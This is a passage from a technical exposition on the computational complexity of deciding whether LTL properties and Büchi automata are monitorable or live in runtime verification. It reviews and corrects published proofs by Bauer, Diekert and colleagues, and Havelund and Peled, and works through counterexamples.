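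A stronger acceptance condition removes the first obstacle. A Streett automaton has a list of pairs (R, P) of sets of states, and for every pair, an accepting path must visit R infinitely often or eventually stay in P. A DBA is the special case with a single pair, where R contains the accepting states and P is empty. Deterministic Streett automata accept all ω-regular languages, and it still takes only polynomial time to find the states from which an automaton accepts nothing or everything.

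Falcone and colleagues state the reachability criterion for these automata, but their definitions of good and bad states do not quite fit infinite runs. Their properties cover finite words as well as infinite ones, so a good state must also accept every finite continuation. For example, a DBA with two states, one of them accepting, that switches state on every letter accepts every infinite word, so its property is trivially monitorable. But neither state is good or bad under their definitions, because from each state some finite continuations end in the accepting state and others in the non-accepting one. For infinite runs, the test has to use the decided states defined above.

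The second obstacle is size, and a different acceptance condition does not remove it. Translating LTL to an NBA can increase the size exponentially, and making the NBA deterministic can increase it exponentially again. Safra (1992), in *Exponential Determinization for ω-Automata with Strong-Fairness Acceptance Condition*, cites an exponential procedure from 1988 for the second step. Together, the two steps give a doubly exponential bound.

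Some formulas do need this much. Kupferman and Vardi's block formulas, in which one block of n bits must match an earlier one, have DBAs. Merging the decided states of a complete DBA gives a monitor that reports every verdict as early as possible. Such a monitor for these formulas needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) states, so the DBA does too. A test that takes linear time in the size of the DBA therefore takes doubly exponential time in n.

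### Searching the sets of states of an NBA

To decide whether a property is monitorable, it is enough to track the set P of states that the NBA can reach on the word read so far, without determinising the whole automaton. Diekert and colleagues track the same sets in the monitor they build from a single NBA. By their criterion, the property is monitorable if and only if every reachable set P can lead to a set P′ that accepts either no words or all words, where a set accepts a word if any of its states does.

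The states in P′ must be tested together, because they can jointly accept every infinite word even when no single state does. This happens in an NBA for FG p ∨ GF ¬p that consists of a two-state automaton for each disjunct, with an initial state in each. Every finite word leads to a set that contains a state from which the first automaton accepts FG p and a state from which the second accepts GF ¬p, so the set accepts every infinite word.

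Bauer's algorithm for NBAs gives the wrong answer on FG p ∨ GF ¬p. A prefix that can still be extended to a bad one cannot be ugly, so the algorithm correctly checks only the remaining prefixes, each of which must have a good extension for the property to be monitorable. But it tests for a good extension by following one path through the NBA and looking for a single suitable state. It finds none for this formula, so it would classify the property as non-monitorable, even though the property holds on every run.

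The criterion with sets can be checked in polynomial space. For an NBA with n states, the search proceeds as follows:

1. Go through all 2ⁿ sets of states, using n bits to store the current set P.
2. Check whether P is reachable from the set of initial states. To do this, guess a word letter by letter, and store only the set reached so far and the number of letters guessed. A shortest word never leads to the same set twice, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ letters, and n bits are enough for the count.
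3. If P is reachable, search in the same way for a set P′ reachable from P that accepts nothing or everything.
4. If there is no such P′, report that the property is not monitorable. Otherwise reuse the memory for the next P.

By Savitch's theorem, a deterministic algorithm can replace the guesses and still use polynomial memory. Unlike guessing alone, it can also confirm that a set is unreachable. For n = 50, there are about 10¹⁵ sets, but the search stores only a small number of them at a time.

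Step 3 includes the test for accepting everything, which also needs polynomial memory. One way to do this test is to search the complement of the NBA for an accepted word. The complement can need roughly (0.76n)ⁿ states, which is more than the subset construction can produce. For n = 20, this is about 4 × 10²³ states, compared with about a million subsets. But describing one state takes only on the order of n log n bits, so the algorithm can generate states as needed and look for a reachable cycle that contains an accepting state.

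### Why polynomial time is unlikely

No polynomial-time algorithm for NBAs exists unless every problem in PSPACE has one. Diekert and colleagues prove this by adapting an argument from a 2012 paper by Diekert and Muscholl. They reduce from universality for nondeterministic finite automata, the PSPACE-complete problem of deciding whether such an automaton accepts every finite word over its alphabet. The automaton accepts a word if at least one of its paths for that word ends in an accepting state.

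Let A be the given automaton, with a non-empty alphabet Γ and one initial state. Assume that every state of A has at least one edge for every letter of Γ. If not, add a rejecting state that loops on every letter, and send the missing edges there. The reduction introduces a new letter b and builds an NBA over Γ together with b. It keeps A's states and edges and adds three states, d, e and f:

- From every accepting state of A, the letter b leads to f, which loops on every letter.
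- From every other state of A, the letter b leads to d.
- From d and e, the letter b leads to d and every letter of Γ leads to e.

The NBA has the same initial state as A, but its accepting states are d and f instead of those of A.

Before the first b, the NBA simulates A. Suppose the run is ubw, where u contains no b. If A accepts u, some path reaches f after the first b, and the NBA accepts for every w. If A rejects u, all paths are in d after the first b. From there, the NBA accepts exactly when b occurs infinitely often, because each b leads to d and every other letter leads to e. If b never occurs, the NBA stays among A's states and rejects.

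Now suppose that A accepts every word over Γ. Then the first b always makes the prefix good, so b is a deciding word and the property is monitorable. The NBA accepts exactly the infinite words that contain b, since a run without b never visits an accepting state. Diekert and colleagues write instead that it accepts all infinite words, but their conclusion still holds.

For the other direction, suppose that A rejects some word u. After ub, the NBA can only be in d. For any finite word v, the NBA accepts ubv followed by b forever and rejects ubv followed by some letter of Γ forever. So no extension of ub is good or bad, which makes ub ugly and the property non-monitorable. The NBA's property is therefore monitorable exactly when A accepts every word. The construction adds only three states and takes polynomial time, which completes the proof.

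For example, let Γ contain only the letter a, and let A accept the words of even length. If the first b comes after an even number of a's, the run satisfies the property at once, so the prefix b is good. If the first b comes after an odd number of a's, b must occur infinitely often, so the prefix ab is ugly.

The assumption about missing edges is necessary, though the published proof does not state it. Suppose Γ contains a and c, and A has one state, which is accepting and has an edge only for a. A rejects every word that contains c, so it is not universal. But if c occurs before the first b, no path of the NBA continues, and the prefix is bad instead of ugly. Any other prefix is already good or becomes good when b follows. The property is therefore monitorable even though A is not universal, so the reduction gives the wrong answer. With the extra rejecting state, c leads to that state and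 cb leads to d, so cb is ugly as intended.

The proof also shows that the difficulty lies in finding out whether some word leads only to rejecting states of A, which may require searching exponentially many sets. Telling whether a reachable set is decided is trivial in these NBAs. Before the first b, no set is decided, since b may never occur or may occur forever. Afterwards, a set accepts everything if it contains f and is undecided otherwise. Knowing that the property is live does not make the problem easier, because every finite word followed by b forever is accepted, and so all the properties in the reduction are liveness properties.

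Bauer also claims PSPACE-hardness for NBAs and gives a different reduction from the same universality problem, but it does not work. It makes two copies of the given automaton over separate alphabets and builds an NBA for runs that repeatedly contain words from the copies, with arbitrary finite words in between. If the given automaton accepts the empty word, every run meets these conditions trivially, so the NBA accepts every run and its property is monitorable whether or not the given automaton is universal. An automaton that rejects the empty word is not universal, so the reduction fails to distinguish universal automata from others in the only case where the question is difficult. Bauer's theorem for NBAs is still correct, because the search through sets proves membership in PSPACE and the reduction by Diekert and colleagues proves hardness.

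The same construction shows that liveness is hard to decide for NBAs. If f is the only accepting state, the NBA accepts nothing from d, so a word that A rejects, followed by b, is now a bad prefix. The property is therefore live exactly when A accepts every word. It is always monitorable, because every prefix that contains a b is good or bad. Liveness is also in PSPACE, because it is enough to check that every reachable set of states accepts some word, so liveness, like monitorability, is PSPACE-complete for NBAs.

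## Why deciding liveness from an LTL formula takes exponential space

Liveness is PSPACE-complete when the input is an NBA, and for years papers reported the same complexity for LTL formulas. The claim goes back to *Relative Liveness and Behavior Abstraction (extended abstract)* (Nitsche and Wolper, 1997). That paper studies relative liveness, which requires that every finite run of a given system can continue within that system so as to satisfy a property. Plain liveness is the case where the system allows every run. *Checking Properties within Fairness and Behavior Abstractions*, Ultes-Nitsche's extended version of the paper, states the result for ω-regular systems and properties. This is correct if Büchi automata describe both, but it does not carry over to formulas, because the NBA can be exponentially larger than the formula.

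Diekert and colleagues thank Bauer for telling them in June 2012 that the published proofs were not convincing and that the question should be considered open. Muscholl and Walukiewicz proved that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete the same year, but published the proof only in their 2015 paper with Diekert. Orna Kupferman and Gal Vardi found the result independently in *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability* (2015). (Moshe Vardi, of the block formulas, is a different author.) The slides for Gal Vardi's talk list the 1997 result as a "wrong upper bound" and cite two works from 2014 that still described the problem as open.

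Because EXPSPACE is strictly larger than PSPACE, the new result rules out any algorithm with polynomial memory.

### Why liveness is harder than safety

Exponential memory is enough to decide liveness. As in the monitor construction, a finite word u is a bad prefix exactly when its set S(u) of NBA states is empty, so the algorithm only has to search for such a word, storing one set at a time. Kupferman and Gal Vardi credit the upper bound to Sistla's *Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic* (1994), which gives the cost as doubly exponential time.

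Sistla also proved that deciding safety from an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, the same complexity as for an NBA. A formula φ is not a safety property if some run violates φ without having a bad prefix. Deleting the states that accept nothing from the NBA for φ and making all the others accepting gives an NBA that recognizes the runs without a bad prefix. The NBA for ¬φ recognizes the violating runs. The algorithm follows one path in each of these two automata to look for a run that both accept. It stores only one state of each automaton at a time, and each state needs only polynomial memory even though there are exponentially many states.

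To decide liveness, the algorithm above has to track all paths in the NBA for φ together, because a word is a bad prefix if no path that reads it can be extended to an accepting one. Negating the formula does not avoid this, because a path in the NBA for ¬φ shows only that one continuation of the word violates φ, and a bad prefix requires every continuation to violate it.

This explains why the obvious method needs exponential memory. Both proofs show that deciding liveness is EXPSPACE-hard, so no cleverer method can avoid using exponential memory.

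### Writing a computation into a prefix

Diekert and colleagues start with an arbitrary problem in EXPSPACE and a Turing machine that solves it. A Turing machine has a tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads and rewrites one cell at a time and can then move to a neighboring cell. On an input w with n letters, the machine uses fewer than 2^N − 2 cells, where N is polynomial in n and at least n + 2. It accepts w if a special symbol f ever appears on the tape. Their reduction turns w into an LTL formula that is live exactly when the machine does not accept w.

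A configuration is the content of all 2^N cells at one moment. The symbol in the head's cell also records the machine's internal state, and the first and last cells are always blank. Since the head moves at most one cell per step, the new symbol in a cell depends only on the old symbols in that cell and its two neighbors. A fixed table lists the allowed combinations of three old symbols and one new one. A sequence of configurations is a correct computation if every step matches this table in every cell.

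The runs of the constructed property spell out configurations letter by letter. Each tape symbol comes with the address of its cell, written as N bits, and the letter $ ends the configuration. A configuration therefore takes 2^N(N + 1) + 1 letters. (Diekert and colleagues give the length as 2^N · N + 1, which leaves out the tape symbols.)

A transcript is a finite word that consists of configurations in this format, starts with the machine's initial configuration on w, has f in its last configuration, and ends with the letter #. A transcript may contain errors, which are cells that do not follow from the previous configuration according to the table. So a transcript exists for every input w, but an error-free one exists only if the machine accepts w.

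### How the rest of the run names a cell

The alphabet contains N further letters, k₁ to k_N. After the transcript, letters may occur in any order, and the ones that occur infinitely often name an address. Bit p of the address is 1 if k_p occurs infinitely often and 0 if it does not. A run satisfies the property in either of two cases:

- The run does not start with a transcript.
- The run starts with a transcript that has an error, at some step, in the cell with the named address.

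Only the inner cells can have errors, since the format already forces the first and last cells to be blank.

Suppose the machine accepts w, and let u be the error-free transcript. Every continuation of u names some address, but u has no error at any address. Every continuation therefore violates the property, so u is a bad prefix and the property is not live.

Now suppose the machine does not accept w, and let u be any finite word. If u starts with a transcript, that transcript has an error in some cell, because otherwise it would be an accepting computation. Appending the letters that name this cell to u, over and over forever, gives a run that satisfies the property. If u does not start with a transcript, we can append $ forever. No transcript contains two $ in a row, so the resulting run does not start with a transcript and therefore satisfies the property. Every finite word thus has a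 satisfying continuation, so the property is live.

In the last case, Diekert and colleagues make the stronger claim that every continuation of u satisfies the property. This is false if u is an unfinished transcript, because a continuation can complete it and then name a cell without an error. The proof still holds because liveness requires only one satisfying continuation.

### An example with four cells

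The actual reduction needs a larger N, but N = 2 is enough to show how it works. The tape then has four cells, with addresses 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose the machine starts on the letter a in cell 01, replaces it with b, moves right, and accepts when it finds a blank. Let Q stand for the head on the a at the start, and R for the head on the blank one step later. The computation has three configurations:

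| Step | Cell 00 | Cell 01 | Cell 10 | Cell 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | blank | Q | blank | blank |
| 1 | blank | b | R | blank |
| 2 | blank | b | f | blank |

With B for a blank, its transcript is

B00 Q01 B10 B11 $ B00 b01 R10 B11 $ B00 b01 f10 B11 $ #.

This word has 40 letters and no errors, so it is a bad prefix. A shorter transcript skips the middle configuration:

B00 Q01 B10 B11 $ B00 b01 f10 B11 $ #.

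It has 27 letters and one error, in cell 10, where the table requires R after the first step. Whether a run that starts with this word satisfies the property depends on which letters recur:

| Letters that occur infinitely often | Named cell | Property |
|---|---|---|
| neither k₁ nor k₂ | 00 | violated |
| only k₂ | 01 | violated |
| only k₁ | 10 | satisfied |
| k₁ and k₂ | 11 | violated |

If we change the machine so that it stays at R forever, the 40-letter transcript also has an error, because f can no longer follow R. Every transcript must contain f, but the new table never allows f to appear, so every transcript now has an error and the property becomes live.

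### Why the formula stays short

An error involves the same cell in two successive configurations, whose two occurrences are 2^N(N + 1) + 1 letters apart. Writing that many copies of X would make the formula exponentially long. Comparing the two addresses directly also fails, because although a formula can easily require, for each p, that some cell in the next configuration has the same p-th bit, a different cell may satisfy this for each p.

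The recurring letters solve this problem because GF k_p has the same truth value at every position of a run. The named address is therefore visible from both places, and the formula can compare each cell with it separately. The following formula, called "here" below, is true at a tape symbol exactly when the symbol's cell has the named address:

(X 1 ↔ GF k₁) ∧ (X² 1 ↔ GF k₂) ∧ … ∧ (Xᴺ 1 ↔ GF k_N).

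For each combination of old symbols x, y, z and new symbol s that the table does not allow, another formula describes the error:

x ∧ Xᴺ⁺¹(y ∧ here ∧ Xᴺ⁺¹ z) ∧ (¬$ U ($ ∧ X((¬$ ∧ ¬#) U (s ∧ here)))).

The first two parts require x, y and z to be in neighboring cells, with y in the named cell. The last part requires s to be in the named cell of the following configuration, after the next $. The number of forbidden combinations depends only on the machine, so it does not grow with w. The complete error condition is that one of these formulas holds somewhere before the first #.

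Each run tests only one address, but a bad prefix must lead to a violation on every continuation, and the continuations together include all 2^N addresses. Checking that a prefix is bad therefore involves exponentially many checks, which a short formula could not list. The block formulas compared distant blocks in a similar way, by placing one of them after the only & in the run.

Checking the format of a transcript is routine by comparison. Only the address, which must increase by 1 from each cell to the next, needs some care. A bit must change exactly when all later bits in the same address are 1. If t holds at tape symbols and at $, the formula X(1 U t) expresses this condition, and N + 1 copies of X lead to the corresponding bit of the next address. The initial configuration needs n + 1 explicit symbols, followed by blanks up to the first $.

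The whole formula has length at most quadratic in N. Diekert and colleagues write "quadratic in n", but N may be a larger polynomial in n, and the length is then still polynomial in n. For N = 20, the formula "here" contains 210 copies of X, while one configuration has more than 22 million letters.

### A second proof with tiles

Diekert and colleagues leave the formula as an exercise, but Kupferman and Gal Vardi give theirs in full, using a reduction from a tiling problem. The problem is to decide whether square tiles of given types can fill a grid with 2ⁿ columns and some number of rows. The input specifies which tiles may be next to each other horizontally and vertically, which tile starts the first row, and which starts the last. The problem is EXPSPACE-complete if n is written in unary, as n strokes. A row of tiles corresponds to a configuration, and the vertical condition corresponds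 to the table.

In a run, each tile takes up n letters, which also encode its column number. The proposition $ marks the end of the grid and may occur again later. If $ occurs only finitely often, the n letters starting at its last occurrence encode a column number, and the formula checks the vertical condition in that column. If $ occurs infinitely often, the formula skips this check. A correct tiling is then a good prefix of the formula and a bad prefix of its negation. Kupferman and Gal Vardi conclude that the problem is EXPSPACE-hard even for a fixed set of propositions, since specifying a column this way requires only $ and the column bits.

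The proof also shows that the shortest bad prefix of a non-live LTL formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length, whereas a safety formula that some run violates always has a bad prefix of at most exponential length. In the Turing machine encoding, a bad prefix has to contain every configuration the machine goes through before it accepts, and a machine that counts in binary on 1,000 cells can go through about 10³⁰¹ of them. The exponential-space algorithm can still detect such a prefix because it never stores the whole word.

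Both reductions rely on continuations that a random process would almost never produce. Kupferman and Gal Vardi also consider prefixes after which a run violates the formula with probability 1 if all further letters are random. Deciding whether a formula has such a prefix is only PSPACE-complete. In the encoding by Diekert and colleagues, a random continuation contains every k_p infinitely often with probability 1, including the one for the last cell, which never has an error. The run therefore violates the property with probability 1 after any transcript, so random continuations don't separate correct transcripts from incorrect ones, the distinction that made liveness hard.

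### Why the proof does not settle monitorability

In the example with four cells, the 27-letter transcript is ugly because, after any finite extension of it, repeating k₁ forever satisfies the property and repeating k₂ forever violates it. The property is therefore not monitorable, even though the machine accepts and the 40-letter transcript is a bad prefix.

Diekert and colleagues make the same observation about rejected inputs of at least three letters. They copy the initial configuration and replace the symbol in the head's cell with f, which gives a transcript with an error in cell 1. Repeating k_N forever names this cell and satisfies the property. Repeating all the letters k₁ to k_N forever names the last cell and violates the property. Both outcomes remain possible after any finite extension, so the transcript is ugly.

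The argument extends to accepted inputs if we write f into a blank cell whose neighbors are also blank. The initial configuration always has such a cell, since N is at least n + 2. No machine can produce f in that cell in one step, so the transcript has an error whatever the machine does with w. The constructed property is therefore non-monitorable for every non-empty input, including those with fewer than three letters.

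A reduction to monitorability must map accepted inputs to monitorable properties and rejected inputs to non-monitorable ones, or the reverse. This construction produces non-monitorable properties in both cases. The tiling formula has the same problem whenever some grid meets every condition except the vertical one, because the last $ can then indicate a column with an error, or $ can recur forever, so that there is no last $ and no column is indicated. Transferring the hardness of liveness to monitorability therefore requires changing the construction.

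## Three conflicting claims about LTL formulas

Published papers give three different answers on how hard it is to decide whether an LTL formula is monitorable. Bauer claimed in 2010 that the problem is PSPACE-complete. Diekert and colleagues wrote in 2015 that they knew only a PSPACE lower bound and an EXPSPACE upper bound. In 2023, Havelund and Peled published a proof that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete. Since EXPSPACE is strictly larger than PSPACE, Bauer's theorem and Havelund and Peled's cannot both be true.

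None of these papers discusses the conflict. Diekert and colleagues do not cite Bauer's 2010 paper, and Havelund and Peled cite neither of the other two papers.

Each answer combines an upper bound with a lower bound, and the two have separate proofs:

| Source | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Bauer | PSPACE, by searching a graph of subformulas | PSPACE, from LTL satisfiability |
| Diekert and colleagues | EXPSPACE, by translating the formula into an NBA | PSPACE, from the result for NBAs |
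| Havelund and Peled | EXPSPACE, by searching the monitor | EXPSPACE, from LTL liveness |

One of the proofs can fail without affecting the other, and a theorem can be true even if its proof is wrong. The counterexamples below are not from the literature, but each is short enough to check by hand.

### The upper bound that nobody disputes

Exponential memory is enough to decide monitorability. For a formula of length m, the monitor construction tracks pairs of state sets from two NBAs with at most 2^(cm) states each, for some constant c. With one bit per state, a pair takes at most L = 2^(cm+1) bits, so there are at most 2^L pairs.

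As with NBAs, the algorithm goes through all pairs one at a time and looks for a reachable one that cannot lead to a good or bad pair.

This requires a test of whether one pair can lead to another. A shortest path has fewer than 2^L steps, which is too many to store, but Savitch's method avoids storing the path. To test whether A leads to B in at most 2^j steps, it tries every pair C as a midpoint and checks whether A leads to C and C leads to B in at most 2^(j−1) steps each. The recursion is L levels deep and stores a few pairs at each level, so it needs memory proportional to L², which is 2^(2cm+2) and still exponential in m.

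Havelund and Peled give a shorter version of this argument in a footnote, where the algorithm guesses the pair instead of trying every pair. Diekert and colleagues get the same bound by running their polynomial-space algorithm for NBAs on an NBA of exponential size.

The bound is a poor guide to whether the method is practical. If both NBAs have 2²⁰ states, a pair takes 256 kibibytes, but L² bits take 512 gibibytes. The bound also does not show that exponential memory is necessary, since another algorithm might not need to store sets of states.

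### Why Bauer's algorithm fails on GF b

Bauer tries to avoid the sets by following single nodes of a tableau, a graph in which each node is a consistent set containing either ψ or ¬ψ for every subformula ψ of φ. A node describes what is true at one position of a run, and the edges enforce the meaning of X and U. For example, if a node contains Xψ, all its successors contain ψ. There can be exponentially many nodes, but each is a list of subformulas that fits in polynomial memory.

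For a node q, let L(q) be the set of infinite words that satisfy every formula in q. Bauer calls such a set dense if every finite word can be extended to a word in it, which is the definition of liveness. By his criterion, φ is non-monitorable exactly when some finite word u can lead to a node q in the tableau for φ and a node q′ in the tableau for ¬φ, with L(q) and L(q′) both dense. The algorithm guesses u letter by letter, storing only the current node in each tableau, then tests both nodes for liveness.

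One direction of the criterion is correct. If L(q) and L(q′) are dense, every finite extension of u has one continuation that satisfies φ and another that violates it, so u is ugly. The other direction already fails for GF b, for which every finite word is ugly. The tableau for this formula has five nodes that some infinite word satisfies:

| Formulas in the node | Words that satisfy them | A finite word with no continuation in the set |
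|---|---|---|
| b, F b, GF b | start with b and have b infinitely often | ∅ |
| ¬b, F b, GF b | start without b and have b infinitely often | {b} |
| b, F b, ¬GF b | start with b and have b finitely often | ∅ |
| ¬b, F b, ¬GF b | start without b and have b later, but finitely often | {b} |
| ¬b, ¬F b, ¬GF b | never have b | {b} |

In the last column, ∅ is the one-letter word in which b is false. Every node fixes whether b is true now, which rules out one of the two possible next letters, so none of the five sets is dense. The algorithm would therefore classify GF b as monitorable. It would do the same for any formula that contains a proposition p, because every node contains either p or ¬p.

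The proof wrongly swaps two quantifiers. If u is ugly, then for every finite word v there is a node from which v has a suitable continuation. Bauer concludes that a single node works for every v. For GF b, the first node in the table works for words that start with b, and the second works for all other non-empty words. Only the union of these two sets is dense.

Removing the present values of the propositions from the nodes would help the criterion with GF b, but not with GF(b ∧ X b), which requires b to hold twice in a row infinitely often. Its nodes also contain X b or ¬X b, so they fix the letter after next. A node with X b has no continuation for ∅∅, and a node with ¬X b has none for ∅{b}. This formula is non-monitorable too, and the modified algorithm would still miss it. Testing several nodes together would fix the problem, but the algorithm would then need to store sets of nodes, and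 a set can contain exponentially many nodes.

The last step of Bauer's algorithm also relies on the 1997 claim that liveness of an LTL formula can be decided in PSPACE, but deciding liveness is EXPSPACE-complete. Even with a correct criterion, an algorithm that calls a general liveness test would need more than polynomial space. His proof therefore does not establish a PSPACE upper bound, although the bound might still hold.

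### A lower bound that holds

Bauer's reduction to G a ∨ GF(a′ ∧ φ) can produce a monitorable formula even when φ is satisfiable, as the counterexample p ∧ X G ¬p showed. The proof assumes that GF(a′ ∧ φ) has neither good nor bad prefixes whenever φ is satisfiable, but this also requires that φ can hold infinitely often in the same run.

Evaluating φ only once, at the start, does not work either. If φ is unsatisfiable, then φ ∧ GF a′ is also unsatisfiable, and therefore monitorable. But if φ is the satisfiable formula G p, then G p ∧ GF a′ is monitorable too, because appending a letter without p to any finite word gives a bad prefix. The reduction needs a φ that some finite word guarantees whatever follows, so that only GF a′ remains undecided.

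The earlier hardness proof achieves this with the end marker, starting from satisfiability over finite words. We can also encode a computation directly, as in the proof for liveness. Take any problem in PSPACE and a deterministic Turing machine that solves it using k cells on the given input, where k is polynomial in the input length. The accepting symbol f, the blank end cells and the table of allowed steps are the same as before. A run spells out the configurations one after another, with $ before the first and after each one, until the letter # ends the computation. Let D be the conjunction of these conditions:

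- The run starts with $, the initial configuration and another $.
- Up to the first #, every letter contains exactly one of the symbols.
- No step before the first # violates the table.
- The symbol f occurs before the first #, and # does occur.

Corresponding cells in successive configurations are k + 1 letters apart. If the table does not allow the new symbol s after the old symbols x, y and z, a violation has the form

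x ∧ X y ∧ X² z ∧ Xᵏ⁺² s,

with no # among the k + 3 letters from x to s. The third condition says that no such pattern occurs before the first #. By treating $ as one more tape symbol, we can also use the table to require that $ and the blank end cells repeat in every configuration. The number of forbidden combinations depends only on the machine, so the length of D is proportional to k.

For the four-cell machine from the liveness example, the computation is now

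$ B Q B B $ B b R B $ B b f B $ #.

Each symbol has its counterpart five letters later. The blank in the third cell becomes R and then f. The word needs no addresses and has 17 letters, compared with 40 in the encoding for liveness.

The reduction outputs D ∧ GF p, where p is a new proposition that may be true or false at any position. The first # serves as the end marker, so by the same argument as before, the formula is non-monitorable exactly when the machine accepts. Deciding monitorability is therefore PSPACE-hard.

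Bauer's own formula also works if we use D as φ. A run can repeat an accepting computation forever, so D can hold infinitely often. His reduction is therefore correct for a family of formulas that is already hard enough, although his claim that it is correct for all formulas is false.

Diekert and colleagues give no separate reduction for LTL. They write that both of their bounds follow "straightforwardly" from the result for NBAs. The upper bound does follow, because every LTL formula has an equivalent NBA of at most exponential size. But some NBAs have no equivalent LTL formula, so we can't derive the lower bound by translating every NBA into a formula of polynomial length. The lower bound is still correct, because the reduction to D ∧ GF p proves it directly.

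Bauer's conclusion that no simple syntactic test for monitorability can run in polynomial time also holds in a slightly weaker form. It follows from PSPACE-hardness only if some problems in PSPACE can't be solved in polynomial time, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved.

### The gap left open in 2015

Diekert and colleagues call the complexity for LTL "wide open". EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, lies between their two bounds because it includes PSPACE and is included in EXPSPACE. They could not show that monitorability is in EXPTIME or that it is EXPTIME-hard. They add that both claims could be false, since a problem outside EXPTIME need not be EXPTIME-hard.

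The liveness proof does not carry over to monitorability, because its formulas are non-monitorable whether or not the machine accepts. The reduction to D ∧ GF p avoids this difficulty because its configurations are short. A formula can reach the corresponding cell in the next configuration with k + 1 copies of X, so a finite word is enough to decide whether a computation is correct. In the liveness proof, the outcome can also depend on which letters recur forever, which no finite word can determine.

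Diekert and colleagues also suggest that deciding monitorability may be easier than building the monitor, so its true complexity might be lower than EXPSPACE. However, they give no algorithm for LTL that uses less than exponential memory.

### Havelund and Peled's reduction from liveness

Havelund and Peled try to transfer the hardness of liveness by putting an F in front of a formula. Their proof rests on the claim that, if φ is satisfiable, Fφ is monitorable exactly when φ has a good prefix. It has three steps:

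1. If φ has a good prefix v, then uv is a good prefix of Fφ for every finite word u, so Fφ is monitorable.
2. If φ is satisfiable, Fφ has no bad prefix, because any finite word can continue with a run that satisfies φ. So if Fφ is monitorable, it must have a good prefix.
3. If Fφ has a good prefix, then some suffix of this prefix is a good prefix of φ.

The procedure for deciding whether a formula ψ is live first checks whether ψ holds on every run, which takes only polynomial memory. If it does, ψ is live. Otherwise, the procedure applies the claim to φ = ¬ψ. The formula ¬ψ has a good prefix exactly when ψ has a bad one, so ψ should be live exactly when F¬ψ is non-monitorable.

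The first two steps are correct. The third, which they introduce with the word "Clearly", is false. Consider

φ = (a ∧ GF a) ∨ (¬a ∧ FG ¬a).

This formula is true at a position if a holds there and infinitely often afterwards, or if a does not hold there and from some point on never holds. It has no good prefix, because every finite word can be extended to an infinite word that violates φ. A nonempty word can be continued with ∅ forever if its first letter contains a, and with {a} forever if it does not. The empty word can be extended to a violating word of either kind.

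But Fφ is true on every run. If a run has infinitely many a's, φ is true at each of them. If it has only finitely many, φ is true at every position after the last one. So the empty word is a good prefix of Fφ, and Fφ is monitorable, although φ has no good prefix. The reduction gives the wrong answer for ψ = ¬φ, which is live and does not hold on every run.

The mistake is again swapping quantifiers. If u is a good prefix of Fφ, then for every continuation there is a position at which φ holds. This position can depend on the continuation and may come after u, but the third step requires a single position within u that works for every continuation.

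A reduction that fails on one unusual formula might still work on the formulas that make liveness hard. We can test this on the property ψ that Diekert and colleagues constructed. A run satisfies ψ if it does not start with a transcript, or if its transcript has an error in the cell named by the letters that recur forever. F¬ψ therefore requires that a transcript with no error in the named cell starts somewhere in the run.

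In the example with four cells, where the letters k₁ and k₂ name the cell, two transcripts are enough to guarantee this:

B00 Q01 B10 B11 $ B00 b01 f10 B11 $ #

B00 Q01 B10 B11 $ B00 f01 R10 B11 $ #

The only error in the first is in cell 10, which should contain R after the first step. The only error in the second is in cell 01, which should contain b. Now suppose that a run contains both, one directly after the other. Whatever follows names exactly one cell:

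| Named cell | First transcript | Second transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | no error there | no error there |
| 01 | no error there | error |
| 10 | error | no error there |
| 11 | no error there | no error there |

At least one of the two transcripts has no errors in the named cell. Together they therefore form a 54-letter word that, appended to any finite word, yields a good prefix of F¬ψ, so F¬ψ is monitorable. The argument also works for the modified machine that stays at R forever, so it does not depend on whether the machine accepts.

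The same construction works for every non-empty input. We write the initial configuration and its correct successor, then replace one blank in the successor with f. If that cell and both its neighbors were blank in the initial configuration, the change creates an error in that cell only. The tape has at least two such cells, so we get the two transcripts we need by using a different cell in each. Havelund and Peled's reduction therefore turns all these formulas into monitorable ones, and would classify ψ as not live even when it is.

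Marking the start of φ with a new proposition start, as in F(start ∧ Xφ), does not repair the proof, because a run can contain the marker twice. Suppose a run begins with the word {start}{start, a}∅. The formula φ above holds after the first marker if a recurs forever, and after the second if a eventually stops. One of these is true in every continuation, so the word is a good prefix.

The formula ¬start U (start ∧ Xφ) counts only the first marker, which fixes the position at which φ has to hold. But this formula is monitorable exactly when φ is, because everything before the marker is irrelevant. The original difficulty therefore returns for φ = ¬ψ, because ψ, and hence ¬ψ, is non-monitorable whether or not the machine accepts.

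The hardness of liveness does carry over to a weaker question, whether a formula has any decided prefix. Havelund and Peled say that a property without one has "zero monitoring information". If ψ is an arbitrary LTL formula and q is a proposition that does not occur in it, then ψ ∧ GF q has no good prefix, since any prefix can be continued with q false forever. Its bad prefixes are those of ψ, because any continuation that satisfies ψ can also contain q infinitely often. The formula thus has a decided prefix exactly when ψ is not live. Deciding whether such a prefix exists is therefore EXPSPACE-hard, and the search through pairs of sets does it in exponential memory.

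This does not settle whether the formula is monitorable. One bad prefix is enough to change the answer to the weaker question, but a run that starts differently may be unable to reach a bad prefix of ψ ∧ GF q, so the formula can have ugly prefixes in either case.

### What later publications say

Havelund and Peled's article, which appeared online in June 2023, extends a 2018 chapter by Peled and Havelund, *Refining the Safety–Liveness Classification of Temporal Properties According to Monitorability*. They describe the additions as more detail on the classification and a comparison with an older hierarchy of temporal properties. They do not list the complexity theorem as an addition, so the claim may go back to 2018.

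In October 2023, Havelund and Peled presented a conference paper, *Monitorability for Runtime Verification*, which again classifies properties by the verdicts a monitor can reach and then discusses algorithms and complexity for safety properties. Its abstract contains neither a correction of the theorem nor a new claim about the complexity of monitorability. Bar-Ilan University's record of the article by Havelund and Peled doesn't mention an erratum either, though university databases often omit them.

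Most recently, Bollig's lecture notes from April 2026 state that deciding monitorability for LTL is PSPACE-hard and in EXPSPACE, and credit both bounds to Diekert and colleagues. They do not mention the claim of EXPSPACE-completeness. Bollig restricts the upper bound to the future fragment of LTL, meaning formulas without operators that refer to earlier positions, such as "previously". All LTL formulas considered here are of this kind.

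The valid proofs therefore establish the same two bounds as in 2015. Improving the upper bound would require an algorithm that does not store sets of NBA states. To raise the lower bound, a proof would have to use formulas whose ugly prefixes depend on whether the machine accepts.

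## A polynomial-space test for LTL that compares pairs of futures

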